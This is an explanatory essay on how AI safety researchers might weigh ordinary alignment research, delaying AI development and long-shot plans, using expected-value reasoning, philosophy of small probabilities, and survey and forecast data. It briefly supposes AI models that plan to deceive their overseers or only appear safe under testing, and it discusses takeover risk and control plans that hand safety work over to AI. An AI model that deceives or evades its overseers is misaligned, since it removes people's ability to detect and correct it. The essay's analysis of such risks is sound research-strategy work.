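Yudkowsky advised people to picture the most likely course of events and look for anything that would improve it a little. For example, interpretability research might let an engineer warn her managers that a model could be planning to deceive them. He expected the managers to carry on anyway, because the evidence would be uncertain and competitors would be close behind. He still thought the warning would leave the world slightly better placed.

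Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that if humanity survives, it will be because his pessimistic picture was wrong in a way that makes the problem easier. He called such a surprise a miracle. Nobody knows in advance what it will be, so the best preparation is something that would help with many different surprises, such as a trusted team that can run large experiments and keep the results private. Suppose there are ten possible surprises, each with a 0.2% chance of saving humanity. A team that raises each chance to 0.25% adds 0.5 percentage points in total, while a project that doubles just one of them adds 0.2.

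Yudkowsky warned against assuming that a particular miracle will happen just because everyone is doomed without it. People who do this rarely stop at one assumption. A researcher might assume that companies will cooperate, then that the first dangerous systems will be easy to understand, and then that she has fifteen years. If she makes five such assumptions, and each independently has a 20% chance of being true, her work is useful in only 1 case in 3,125. Yudkowsky thought that most people don't keep count, and that even a good argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption would justify doing so only once.

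He also thought that plans usually work much less well than they seem to on paper. He guessed that in a new and hostile field, a plan that seems certain to work has perhaps a 50% chance, and one that seems to have a 40% chance has none. He gave no data for these figures, and the second would rule out practically every long shot. Applying a smaller discount to a plan's apparent odds is easier to defend, since designers of a new kind of rocket also tend to discover problems they hadn't thought of.

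### Playing to one's outs

Ladish accepted the aim of raising the log-odds of survival but disliked calling it "dying with dignity", which to him suggested a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He preferred "playing to one's outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind can try to lose more slowly, but she will probably still lose. She can instead work out which cards would let her win, called her outs, and play so that she is ready if she draws one.

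Ladish considered playing to one's outs the same strategy as Yudkowsky's, with a more motivating name. A leading alignment researcher had told him that hearing every plan would fail had hurt their motivation. Ladish admitted that he didn't know of any outs. He thought playing to them could mean spending most of one's time searching for a workable approach, looking for very talented researchers, or finding policies that would give everyone more time.

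He distinguished between assuming something because it is convenient and working on something that has to succeed regardless. Suppose every realistic route to survival requires both a treaty and a way to verify it. A researcher can assume there will be a treaty while she designs the verification, since her design is useless without one. But if the treaty has a 5% chance of happening, she should multiply the value of her work by 5% before deciding whether to do it.

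Several commenters on Ladish's post objected that a card player knows what is in her deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. A way that looks promising may not work, and the ways people can think of may be a small part of the total.

Suppose a campaigner knows of one way for humanity to survive, with a 2% chance of working, while ways she hasn't thought of have a combined chance of 10%. A drastic action would double the first chance to 4% but halve the second to 5%, by destroying trust between researchers, companies and governments. This would lower the total chance of survival from 12% to 9%, but she would think she had doubled it because she counts only the way she knows. The situation may also be less bad than it looks, in which case ordinary careful work is better than a desperate gamble.

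Ladish agreed that outs are hard to find, but thought that in most worlds where humanity survives, some people find one and act on it. He was more worried that pessimism would stop people from making good plans than that his phrase would encourage bad ones. The commenter who had suggested the screaming replied that a harmful plan is much easier to invent than a good one, so a few reckless readers could outweigh many sensible ones. Ladish answered that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The example is not very reassuring, because the cult killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

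### Why both reject violence and deception

Yudkowsky and Ladish both rejected the idea that believing everyone is about to die justifies almost any act. Ladish wrote that most violent or crazy plans are stupid and unlikely to work, and that playing to one's outs does not justify carrying out bad plans.

Yudkowsky compared such plans with robbing a bank to give the money to the poor. The robber counts the people he helps but overlooks the chance of getting caught, the damage to his cause's reputation and what happens to a society where people rob banks for good causes. Yudkowsky argued that these are consequences too, so a calculation that omits them is wrong. He thought no extreme and unethical act would save the world in practice, so the people who committed one would give up their principles without achieving their goal.

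Yudkowsky objected to comforting lies because if people concerned about AI risk lie about how much hope there is, others can no longer learn anything from what they say. If a real chance of survival appears, those who are concerned will need others to believe them quickly. MIRI's 2024 strategy update similarly describes candid and honest communication as a good default. Yudkowsky also advised against public panic, because it makes the belief in danger look like a sign of instability.

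One reader replied that people should still break ethical rules if doing so would add even 1 in 100,000 to the chance of survival. But nobody can estimate the effect of a drastic act that precisely. A 1% chance that the act backfires and lowers the chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point would cancel the gain. It may be impossible to tell whether such an act would help or harm, and the person planning it is a poor judge, so a firm rule against violence and deception is safer than a new calculation each time.

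### Tightrope scenarios and wishful thinking

In a talk in London in May 2023, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI advised people to plan mostly for the tightrope scenario, where the outcome depends on what they do, even if it is not very likely. The bumper, waterfall and tightrope scenarios come from his slides, *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*.

Garfinkel sorted the scenarios by how much protection the world will need. Weak rules are enough in a bumper scenario, while only implausibly strict ones would work in a waterfall scenario. He expected the risk to rise as AI grows more powerful and then fall as people learn to make it safe, defend themselves against it and restrict its use. Alexander Saeri's write-up of the talk, which Garfinkel checked quickly, describes the aim as compressing this curve, so that the risk has a lower peak and falls sooner. Even voluntary safety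 standards could help, because governments might later turn them into law.

Written as a formula, the value of a project is

P(tightrope) × gain in that scenario + P(other scenarios) × gain in those

Suppose the tightrope scenario has a 10% chance. In that scenario, one project would lower the risk by 1 percentage point and another would lower it by 3, and neither has any effect in other scenarios. Multiplying both figures by 10% gives the expected reductions, and the second project is still three times as good, so someone who simply assumes the tightrope scenario will choose correctly between them.

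Judging a project only by its effect in the tightrope scenario goes wrong when the project also affects other scenarios. Suppose the tightrope scenario has a 10% chance and a bumper scenario has a 50% chance. A reckless plan would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points in the tightrope scenario, but would create a 3% risk of catastrophe in the bumper scenario. Across both scenarios, the plan removes 1 percentage point of risk and adds 1.5, so it does harm overall.

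It also goes wrong when people gradually shift from assuming that effort matters to assuming that their own plan will work. Effort could matter in many ways, including some nobody has thought of. A particular plan works in far fewer cases, so its supporters need evidence that those cases are likely.

### The mugger and the vast reward

Even someone who estimates the odds correctly has to decide how much weight to give a very small chance. Under expected value theory, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. Under this rule, a tiny chance of a vast benefit can outweigh a nearly certain but modest benefit.

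*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) shows how this can lead to absurd results. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him a magical reward the next day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will keep his promise. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected reward is 100 happy days, and Pascal hands over the wallet. The story involves no infinite values, so rejecting infinity doesn't solve the problem, which Yudkowsky had named in 2007.

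One reply is that a larger promise should be harder to believe. In the dialogue, Pascal says there might be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will return ten times the money, but a much smaller chance that he will return 2,000 times the money. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows, the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. Some philosophers add that refusing the mugger might have an equally remote chance of bringing an equally large reward, so the two possibilities cancel out.

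A researcher can ask the same questions about a long shot. If the only reason to give a project a 1 in a million chance of success is that nobody can rule success out, there may be an equally good reason to think it would do harm. An experiment or a partial proof gives her a reason to think one outcome is more likely than the other.

The choice between two projects that would prevent the same catastrophe depends mainly on their chances of success, not on the size of the reward. If a long shot has a 3 in a million chance of preventing a takeover and reliable work has a 2 in a million chance, the long shot is better whether eight billion lives are at stake or a trillion. The problem of vast rewards arises when someone compares AI safety with a more certain good, such as saving a few people from malaria, or when the long shot promises a far better future than ordinary safety work could bring.

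### A defence of fanaticism

In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that a large enough reward can make up for any nonzero probability, however low. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that a chance ε of getting V is better than getting v for certain.

Wilkinson's main example is a donor with $2,000. She can save one person from malaria for certain, or pay for research that has a tiny chance of letting infinitely many happy people live in the distant future. Wilkinson accepts that choosing the research seems wrong to most people. But he puts little trust in intuitions about small probabilities, because people often treat even a 1% chance as zero. In one study, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

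Wilkinson's simplest argument for fanaticism uses a series of small trades. Most people would give up the certainty of saving one life for a 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion. They should then accept a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more, and so on. After about 14 million such trades, the chance of saving anyone is below 1 in a million. If each trade is an improvement, the last option must be better than the first. One can reject the argument by holding that at some point no reward could make up for a tiny loss of probability, and Wilkinson admits that some people will find this easier to accept than fanaticism.

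He argues that rejecting fanaticism creates further problems. Someone who rejects it may have to change their choice when every possible outcome becomes, say, twice as valuable, even though the probabilities stay the same. Otherwise, there must be two almost equal probabilities such that no reward at the lower one, however vast, is better than a reward at the higher one, however small.

Some ways of rejecting fanaticism also make a choice depend on events it can't affect. For example, some economists put an upper limit on how much an outcome can count. Extra lives then count for less in a world that already contains a lot of good, so a donor might have to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt before deciding whether to take a risk today.

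If Wilkinson is right, a researcher can't reject a long shot just because its chance of success is small. But his argument doesn't favour every long shot. It implies only that some reward would be large enough to justify the gamble, and the reward on offer may be smaller than that. The researcher also still has to estimate the probability, and may get it wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### Ignoring very small chances

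Others think people may treat a sufficiently small probability as zero. Wilkinson discusses two arguments for this. The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that nobody can calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so a reasonable decision rule has to allow some error. He concludes that if people may ignore an outcome with a probability of exactly zero, they may also ignore one with a probability very close to zero. Bradley Monton argues that maximising expected value works well over many repeated choices, but a person lives only once and makes too few choices for the unlikely successes to happen.

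Wilkinson replies to Smith that if people may ignore any chance below ε, the same tolerance lets them ignore one slightly above it, and by repeating this step they could end up ignoring every chance, however large. He thinks Monton's argument works better for choices about one's own life than for moral ones, because the state of the world depends on the decisions of a great many people, and some of them will have unlikely successes.

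The result for a researcher depends on how low a probability must be before she ignores it. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. That threshold would rule out many long shots, but also the reliable work in the running example, which has only a 1 in 28,000 chance of preventing a takeover. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which would let Pascal refuse to hand over his wallet but leave nearly every estimate in AI safety unchanged.

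She also has to decide whether to measure her own chance of making a difference or the whole group's. Her own work falls below Buffon's limit, but the 1,000 researchers in the example together lower the risk by 5 percentage points. If each of them ignored her own contribution because it was so small, the whole reduction would be lost. So a limit on small probabilities makes more sense for a whole research programme than for one person's share of it, and a long-shot programme with a 1% chance of success would be well above Buffon's limit.

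### Wanting to make a difference oneself

A researcher may prefer reliable work for the more personal reason that she does not want to find out at the end of her career that she achieved nothing. Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill examine this motive in *On the Desire to Make a Difference* (2024) and argue that wanting the world to be better and wanting to make it better oneself can lead to different choices, especially for someone who dislikes risk.

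To see how, suppose that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. Without the researcher, the field will achieve 10 units of good if it is easy and none if it is hard. She can choose between two projects:

| | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Without her | 10 | 0 |
| Reliable project | 11 | 1 |
| Risky project | 2 | 12 |

The reliable project always adds 1 unit. The risky project moves people from methods that suit an easy problem to methods that suit a hard one, so it loses 8 units if the problem is easy and gains 12 if it is hard. Someone who wants to be sure of making a positive difference will choose the reliable project. But the world then has an equal chance of getting 11 units or 1, whereas the risky project gives it an equal chance of 12 or 2. The world's prospects are therefore better with the risky project, even as judged by someone who dislikes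 risk.

The same motive can also leave a group worse off. Suppose each of 1,000 researchers can either save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 200. If they all choose the certain option, they save 1,000 lives. If they all take the risk and their chances are independent, most of them will save nobody, but together they will save 2,000 lives on average, with about a 97% chance of saving at least 1,000.

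Many long shots in AI safety rest on the same assumptions, so they may all fail together, and the group can't rely on a few successes as it can in this example. Even then, a researcher who cares about the outcome should worry about the risk to the world rather than whether her own project will work.

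## Comparing the three in one calculation

Ordinary research, delay and long shots all lower the same quantity, the probability of a takeover, so a researcher choosing between them can put all three into one calculation:

1. List the scenarios that would change how useful the work is, such as alignment being easy or hard.
2. Give each scenario a probability, so that they add up to 100%.
3. Estimate how much one unit of each kind of work lowers takeover risk in each scenario. In the running example, a unit is one researcher working for five years.
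4. Subtract offsets, such as work that a company would have done anyway.
5. Multiply each result by the probability of its scenario and add them up.

As a formula, where Σ means the sum over all the scenarios, this is

value = Σ P(scenario) × (risk removed − offset)

The value can be negative, and it shrinks towards zero for someone who isn't sure whether the work helps or harms.

### The running example, one assumption at a time

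One more researcher has about a 1 in 28,000 chance of preventing a takeover in the running example. If she works on delay instead, she has to gain the field 1.8 days to do as much good. A long shot helps only in the 30% of cases that would otherwise go badly, so her work has to make it succeed with a chance of about 1 in 8,300:

30% × 1/8,300 ≈ 1/28,000

Chances this small are hard to judge, so it may be easier to think about a group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 researchers leave ordinary research. To make up for the research they would have done, they have to gain nearly seven months of delay between them, or work on a long shot with about a 1.2% chance of succeeding in the cases that would otherwise go badly.

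Lifland's group estimated that Anthropic's six-week pause would delay dangerous systems by two or three days. To gain the 1.8 days needed to break even, a researcher would need most of the credit for a pause of that size. She would do better to influence a law. The same group thought a law requiring the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed would delay fully automated AI research by about two months, so she would break even if her work raised the chance of such a law by 3 percentage points. For long shots, there is no comparable evidence on whether the threshold is realistic, only the judgment of people who know the idea well.

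The thresholds also depend on the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one of them.

| Change to the example | Chance that one researcher's ordinary work prevents a takeover | Delay that does as much good | Chance of success that a long shot needs from one researcher's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 28,000 | 1.8 days | 1 in 8,300 |
| 3,000 researchers instead of 1,000 | 1 in 55,000 | 0.6 days | 1 in 14,000 |
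| Two years left instead of five | 1 in 49,000 | 0.7 days | 1 in 16,000 |
| Risk falls by 1 point per doubling instead of 5 | 1 in 139,000 | 1.8 days | 1 in 42,000 |
| Companies would have done four fifths of her research anyway | 1 in 139,000 | 0.4 days | 1 in 42,000 |
| AI makes researchers five times as productive in the final year | 1 in 22,000 | 0.7 days | 1 in 5,900 |

(The long-shot column allows for changes in the total risk. With 3,000 researchers, for example, the field does twice as much work in total and the risk falls to 25%.)

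A larger field makes ordinary work less valuable, because each person adds a smaller share of the total. It also makes delay easier to justify, because more people can use each extra day. With two years left, the researcher achieves less in total because she has less time to work, but each of her years is worth about 1.4 times as much as in the original example, since the field will have done less work by the end.

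Assuming that alignment is harder doesn't change the delay she needs. If each doubling of effort removes only 1 point of risk, her research is worth a fifth as much, but so is the research that everyone else does during an extra day. Long shots look better under this assumption because they don't depend on ordinary research. People who disagree about how hard alignment is should therefore disagree more about long shots than about whether to work on delay or research.

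If companies would have done most of a researcher's work anyway, her own contribution falls but the value of a day's delay stays the same, so the delay needed to match her contribution drops to about nine hours. This row assumes that nobody cancels out the delay, but a rival might use the time to catch up.

### Easy, intermediate and hard cases

So far the example has used a single average for how much each doubling of effort helps. But the same research may be very useful if alignment is moderately hard and nearly useless if it is extremely hard.

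Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from 2023, describes three scenarios that differ in how hard it is to make AI safe. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient. These include human feedback and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to judge its own answers by written principles. In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is plausible but enough focused work can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic considers a wide range of difficulties plausible and doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

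The figures in this table are invented for the calculation. They average to the same 30% risk and 5 points per doubling as before.

| | Easy | Intermediate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Takeover risk | 2% | 40% | 85% |
| Fall in risk per doubling of effort | 1 point | 14 points | 1.5 points |
| Chance that one researcher prevents a takeover | 1 in 139,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 92,000 |
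| Share of the total benefit of ordinary research | 10% | 84% | 6% |
| Share of all takeovers | 3% | 40% | 57% |

Ordinary research gets most of its value from the case where alignment is of intermediate difficulty, while most takeovers happen in the case where it is hard. A long shot that works equally well in all the bad cases still needs a 1 in 8,300 chance of success from one researcher's work. If it helps only in the hard case, it needs a 1 in 4,700 chance. If it helps only in the intermediate case, it mostly competes with research that is already likely to work.

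Suppose a pessimist gives the easy and intermediate cases 20% each and the hard case 60%. Total risk rises to 59%. Ordinary research becomes only a little less valuable, at 1 in 36,000, because the intermediate case still has a fair chance. But a long shot now needs only a 1 in 21,000 chance per researcher, a threshold 2.5 times lower than before. The pessimist therefore has good reason to favour long shots, but not to dismiss ordinary research.

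Anthropic similarly plans to concentrate on the intermediate scenario, where research is most likely to matter, while trying to be useful in the others. It wants better ways to make AI systems safe and to test how safe they are. If alignment turns out to be impossible, the failure of the safety methods would be an important sign of that, and the tests would help convince others to stop.

A single project can therefore belong to more than one of the three accounts. Suppose an interpretability tool has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a takeover in the intermediate case by revealing a fault that engineers then fix. In the hard case, it has a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing one by convincing governments to stop. With the original probabilities, the total is

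30% × 1/10,000 + 20% × 1/5,000 ≈ 1/14,000

Someone who counted only the repairs would have put the tool's value at 1 in 33,000, less than half the real figure.

It is hard to know which case is the real one. Anthropic warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. A model that passes even very hard tests could be safe or could only be acting as if it were, and Anthropic hoped interpretability would help tell the difference. The behaviour of current models can settle little. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes most of them as pretty well aligned, but its author is still very worried about later ones.

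Preparing for every case at once can also require contradictory actions. Anthropic builds leading models partly because it thinks researchers need them to study the most serious problems. That is reasonable if alignment is fairly easy, but critics object that it makes things worse if alignment is nearly impossible. In the running example, safety research loses 83 researcher-years of work if dangerous systems arrive one month earlier. A company that brings them forward by a month has to learn enough from its stronger models to make up for that loss.

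### Greenblatt's plans

Another way to divide up the future is by political will, meaning how much governments and companies are willing to do about misaligned AI. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) divides it this way into five possible situations in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. They differ mainly in lead time, the time developers can spend on safety before a rival catches up.

| Plan | Who acts | Lead time | What happens |
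|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years | Heavy investment in safety while AI advances slowly |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | A focused safety effort during the lead |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | The company spends its lead on misalignment and quickly hands the work over to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | The team uses limited computing power to get safety research out of AI systems and prepare a handover |
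| E | Almost nobody | None | People outside try to increase political will |

Greenblatt estimated the takeover risk at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He concluded that most effort should go into making Plans C and D work better, which gives the staff and leaders of AI companies a lot of responsibility. He accepted that a handover under Plan C might be "janky".

Concentrating on the plan with the lowest risk can miss larger benefits, because that plan may be unlikely and new research may add little to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that Plan A has a 5% chance of happening and Plan D a 40% chance. A new monitoring method lowers the risk by 1 percentage point under Plan A, where governments would have found something similar anyway, and by 3 points under Plan D. Its expected benefit is 0.05 points from Plan A and 1.2 points from Plan D. Work that a small team could use without much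 money or support is therefore worth more than it would seem to someone who assumes the world will be well run.

But people can also change which plan happens. By Greenblatt's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the total risk by 0.68 percentage points. In the running example, about 190 researchers would each have to work for five years to lower it as much. A single researcher would match her own five years of research if she had a 1 in 19,000 chance of changing the outcome from Plan E to Plan A. Most political work aims at smaller steps, such as from Plan D to Plan C, which remove less risk but are probably easier to achieve.

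Greenblatt later helped write *AI 2040: Plan A*, which uses the same letters for slightly different plans. According to thezvi's summary, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the new Plan B includes sabotaging rival projects to gain time, and the new Plan D is a race to superintelligence. Greenblatt's earlier risk estimates therefore don't apply to these plans.

Greenblatt recommended work on Plans C and D in October 2025 and then helped write a long proposal for Plan A. The two are consistent, because most effort can go to the likely scenarios while a few people work on an unlikely one with a very large benefit. In July 2026 he still thought Plan A wasn't likely to happen, but said that pushing for something like it seemed worthwhile, partly because an incomplete version would still help. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* likewise presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction.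 Nate Soares of MIRI doubted that Plan A would work as written, but thought trying it might produce evidence that convinced world leaders to shut AI development down completely. An estimate of Plan A's own success would not include that benefit.

A commenter on *AI 2040* wanted to go much further and put most of the field's energy into preparing for the unlikely case where enough political will suddenly appears. Suppose this has a 5% chance of happening. If it does, a team that has prepared a detailed agreement raises the chance of a successful deal by 10 percentage points, and a deal lowers the risk from 30% to 7%. The benefit is

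5% × 10% × 23 points ≈ 0.12 points

That equals the ordinary work of about 32 researchers. A team of ten that could do this would be a very good investment, but the figures don't justify moving hundreds of people. Once there is a good plan, each extra person would improve it much less.

### How timelines change the answer

How much time is left affects every row of the calculation, and forecasts disagree widely. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, the median respondent gave an even chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Only 22% of respondents gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2030, while 73% gave it at least an even chance by 2035.

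In another survey, from 2023, 2,778 AI researchers in general expected a much longer wait. Half of their median dates fell between about 2045 and some time after 2120, though the question was about the full automation of work, which is a higher bar. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose careers in AI safety, which would make the dates in the 2026 survey earlier.

Individual forecasters are very uncertain too. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. But in January 2026 Lifland, one of its authors, gave his own range for superintelligence as 2028 to 2165, with a 10% chance of it coming earlier and a 10% chance of it coming later. Another author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a range from 2027 to 2195. A single number, such as the five years in the running example, leaves out nearly all of this uncertainty.

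The philosopher Toby Ord compared early and late work on existential risks in a 2014 essay. People who work closer to the time of the danger know more about it and can aim at the actual problem. Early work is better for choosing a direction, helping a field grow and doing research in which each step depends on the last. So early researchers should do different things from late ones, and a general rule such as "wait until the problem is clearer" would be wrong.

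A year later Owen Cotton-Barratt, then also at Oxford, argued that people should give extra weight to the possibility that a risk arrives soon, because fewer people will have worked on it by then and later work will come too late to help. In the running example, suppose dangerous systems are equally likely to arrive in two years or in eight. A year of research done now has about a 1 in 97,000 chance of preventing a takeover if they arrive in two years, and 1 in 180,000 if they arrive in eight. The early case therefore accounts for about 65% of the expected benefit, and more if the field keeps growing.

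Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions how far this goes. Leverage here means how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be right, before multiplying by that timeline's probability. The note compares worlds where AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

Its main addition is that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. To estimate how good that future would be, the two authors each multiplied four probabilities: that people avoid an extreme concentration of power, that they avoid other catastrophes such as a war, that they give influence to people with good enough values, and that they reason and bargain their way to a good outcome from there.

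| Year of full automation | Value of the future without a takeover, first author | Second author |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

A value of 1 is a nearly ideal future. The first author's estimates are roughly three to five times the second's, mostly because the second is much more pessimistic about people's values. But both rank 2035 first. They think very fast progress would make it easier for a few people to seize power, and that a long wait would give authoritarian governments, especially China's, more influence over the future.

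By these estimates, someone should prepare for 2027 rather than 2035 only if her work would lower the risk at least 1.29 to 1.54 times as much in the 2027 case. The running example suggests that a researcher who can start immediately meets this condition. At the end of 2026, one year is left in the 2027 case and nine in the 2035 case, so total effort reaches 6,000 and 14,000 researcher-years respectively. A year of research done now lowers the risk 2.3 times as much in the 2027 case. After the adjustment for a better future in 2035, it is still 1.5 to 1.8 times as valuable. Preparing for 2027 is then the better choice if that date is at least 55% to 66% as likely as 2035.

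A funder's position is different because money can grow. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, resources would grow twofold to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. Even doubling nearly makes up for the lower value of each unit of work in a larger field, and the better future is enough to favour waiting until 2035. A very large sum is also hard to spend well in a single year, because new organisations have no time to train anyone.

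Forethought therefore concludes that work to prevent a takeover probably has the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated in 2 to 10 years. It suggests that researchers focus on the early part of that range and funders on the later part, and that people who want to improve the future in other ways plan for automation in 10 years or more. Forethought acknowledges that it could easily have reached a different ranking on a different day or with a slightly different model. Its estimates are too uncertain to settle whether 2027 or 2035 matters more, but they show that a high risk and a small field aren't enough to decide the question.

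Timelines matter more for some projects than others. Telling school pupils about AI safety or supporting politicians who are just starting out can hardly help by 2027. Building up safety research in China takes years and matters more if China later leads in AI. A detailed plan that uses only existing methods is most useful if little time is left, because with more time, better methods would replace it.

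The same applies to a company's own timetable. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* describes a responsible AI developer and suggests what it should do before AI makes its software research more than about three times as fast. The developer would spend most of its safety budget on preparation, by warning others about the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research and improving its security. It would also improve its models' capabilities as fast as it could, to stay relevant. The last recommendation is the most disputed, because it leaves everyone else less time.

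### Why a field should divide its effort

If the calculation puts one kind of work ahead, that work may be the right choice for one more person, but almost certainly not for the whole field, because the first people to join an approach usually take its best opportunities.

Suppose each approach lowers the risk by a fixed amount every time the effort put into it doubles. The benefit from one more person is then proportional to

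promise of the approach ÷ number of people already working on it

If technical research is three times as promising as international coordination but has 900 people to coordination's 100, the next person does three times as much good in coordination. That advantage disappears when 750 people work on research and 250 on coordination. One more person would then do equal good in either, so the field can't do better by moving anyone.

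*Plan 1 and Plan 2* uses this reasoning to argue for more work on stopping the race to superintelligence. Plan 1 is an international agreement to stop, followed by a safer attempt later. Plan 2 is making superintelligence go well even if the race continues. The author thinks Plan 2 gets far more money, so even someone who places more hope in Plan 2 may do more good by helping Plan 1. A commenter added that a field should divide its resources according to how likely each plan is to work, but the next person should choose based more on which plan others have neglected.

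Michael Dickens reached a similar conclusion in his review of 34 areas of work and 77 organisations for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. A quick estimate in the review suggests that getting research adopted receives less than 10% as much funding as the research itself. He also cites a count based on LinkedIn data that found three times as many AI governance researchers as advocates. Policy research works best over 10 to 20 years, and he doubts there is that much time left. He therefore recommended talking to policymakers about the risk and drafting laws.

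An approach may get little money because good projects are hard to find or because it can do harm, so a small budget doesn't prove that it deserves more. Some people whom Dickens respects think advocacy backfires by default. He replied that peaceful protests had increased public support in the studies he reviewed, so milder forms of advocacy probably don't backfire either. He also said he hadn't seriously tried to measure how much money goes to each kind of work. It is therefore plausible that advocacy should get a larger share, but his argument doesn't support a shift as large as the one he wants.

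A field's ideal division of effort is also a poor guide to how one person should spend her week. Suppose a group has three theorists and a lawyer. In a year, each theorist can produce one unit of theory or 0.2 units of policy, and the lawyer can produce one unit of policy or 0.1 units of theory. If they specialise, they produce three units of theory and one of policy. If each instead spends three quarters of the year on theory and one quarter on policy, the group divides its time in the same proportions but produces only about 2.3 units of theory and 0.4 of policy, because everyone spends part of the year on work they are worse at.

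Trying several approaches also helps the field learn. If all 1,000 researchers worked on one method and it failed with a year to go, nobody would know enough about the alternatives to switch. A few people who have already worked on another method can teach the rest. Forethought similarly argues that researchers who prepare for short timelines can move on to other problems if timelines turn out to be long.

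Delay and research need each other even more directly, because extra time is useless if nobody does research in it. Suppose x of the 1,000 researchers switch to buying time, and each of them gains the field 3.65 days, or a hundredth of a year. The research done before dangerous systems arrive is

(1,000 − x) × (5 + 0.01x) researcher-years

If nobody switches, this is 5,000. It peaks at 5,625 when 250 people switch, and falls to zero if everyone does. If each person who switched could gain 18 days, the best number to switch would be 450. However good people are at buying time, the best number in this model is never more than half of the field.

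Larsen and colleagues recommended that 40% to 60% of alignment researchers work on buying time. In this model, 40% is right only if each person who does so buys about nine days, five times the 1.8-day threshold. No gain per person, however large, would justify 60%. But the model treats everyone as equally good at research. If the people who switch are less productive researchers than those who stay, as Larsen and colleagues intended, the best share is higher.

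### What specialists want more of

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* also asked people in the field where extra effort should go. The respondents were going to the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small conference for people who work on threats to humanity's survival. The published results cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers.

Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The running example's 30% falls between the median and the mean. But the survey's question combined very different outcomes. Greenblatt, for instance, guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of people alive and would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction.

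Respondents rated each kind of risk from −2 (much less effort) to +2 (much more effort). The strongest support was for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. This scored 0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more effort on it. Work on making the future better if humanity survives scored 0.51. Misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14, a slight preference for less effort.

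That last result depends on timelines. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. This fits the calculation for a researcher who can start now, whose work on takeover matters more if little time is left.

The survey also let people choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. The question was about extra resources, and technical research already employs more than half of the field, so people who value it highly could still prefer to strengthen something smaller.

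Some readers objected to the sample. One commenter thought the organisers had invited mostly people with similar views, representing perhaps 30% of the thinking about AI safety, and had given them essays that argued for more work on human power grabs. An organiser accepted that the event had a particular focus but replied that attendees had voted on which essays to promote, and that many had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter said the few sharpest critics of the majority view matter more than the average of a large group.

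The wording may also have affected the answers, since some respondents may have imagined a growing budget and asked for more of everything, while others imagined a fixed one and had to cut something. That difference could partly explain the slight preference for less work on misaligned AI. With only 59 respondents, an average of −0.14 is too close to zero to show that specialists as a whole want to cut this work. The support for advocacy and policy is clearer and matches Dickens's view of what the field has neglected, though many of the same people and ideas probably influenced both.
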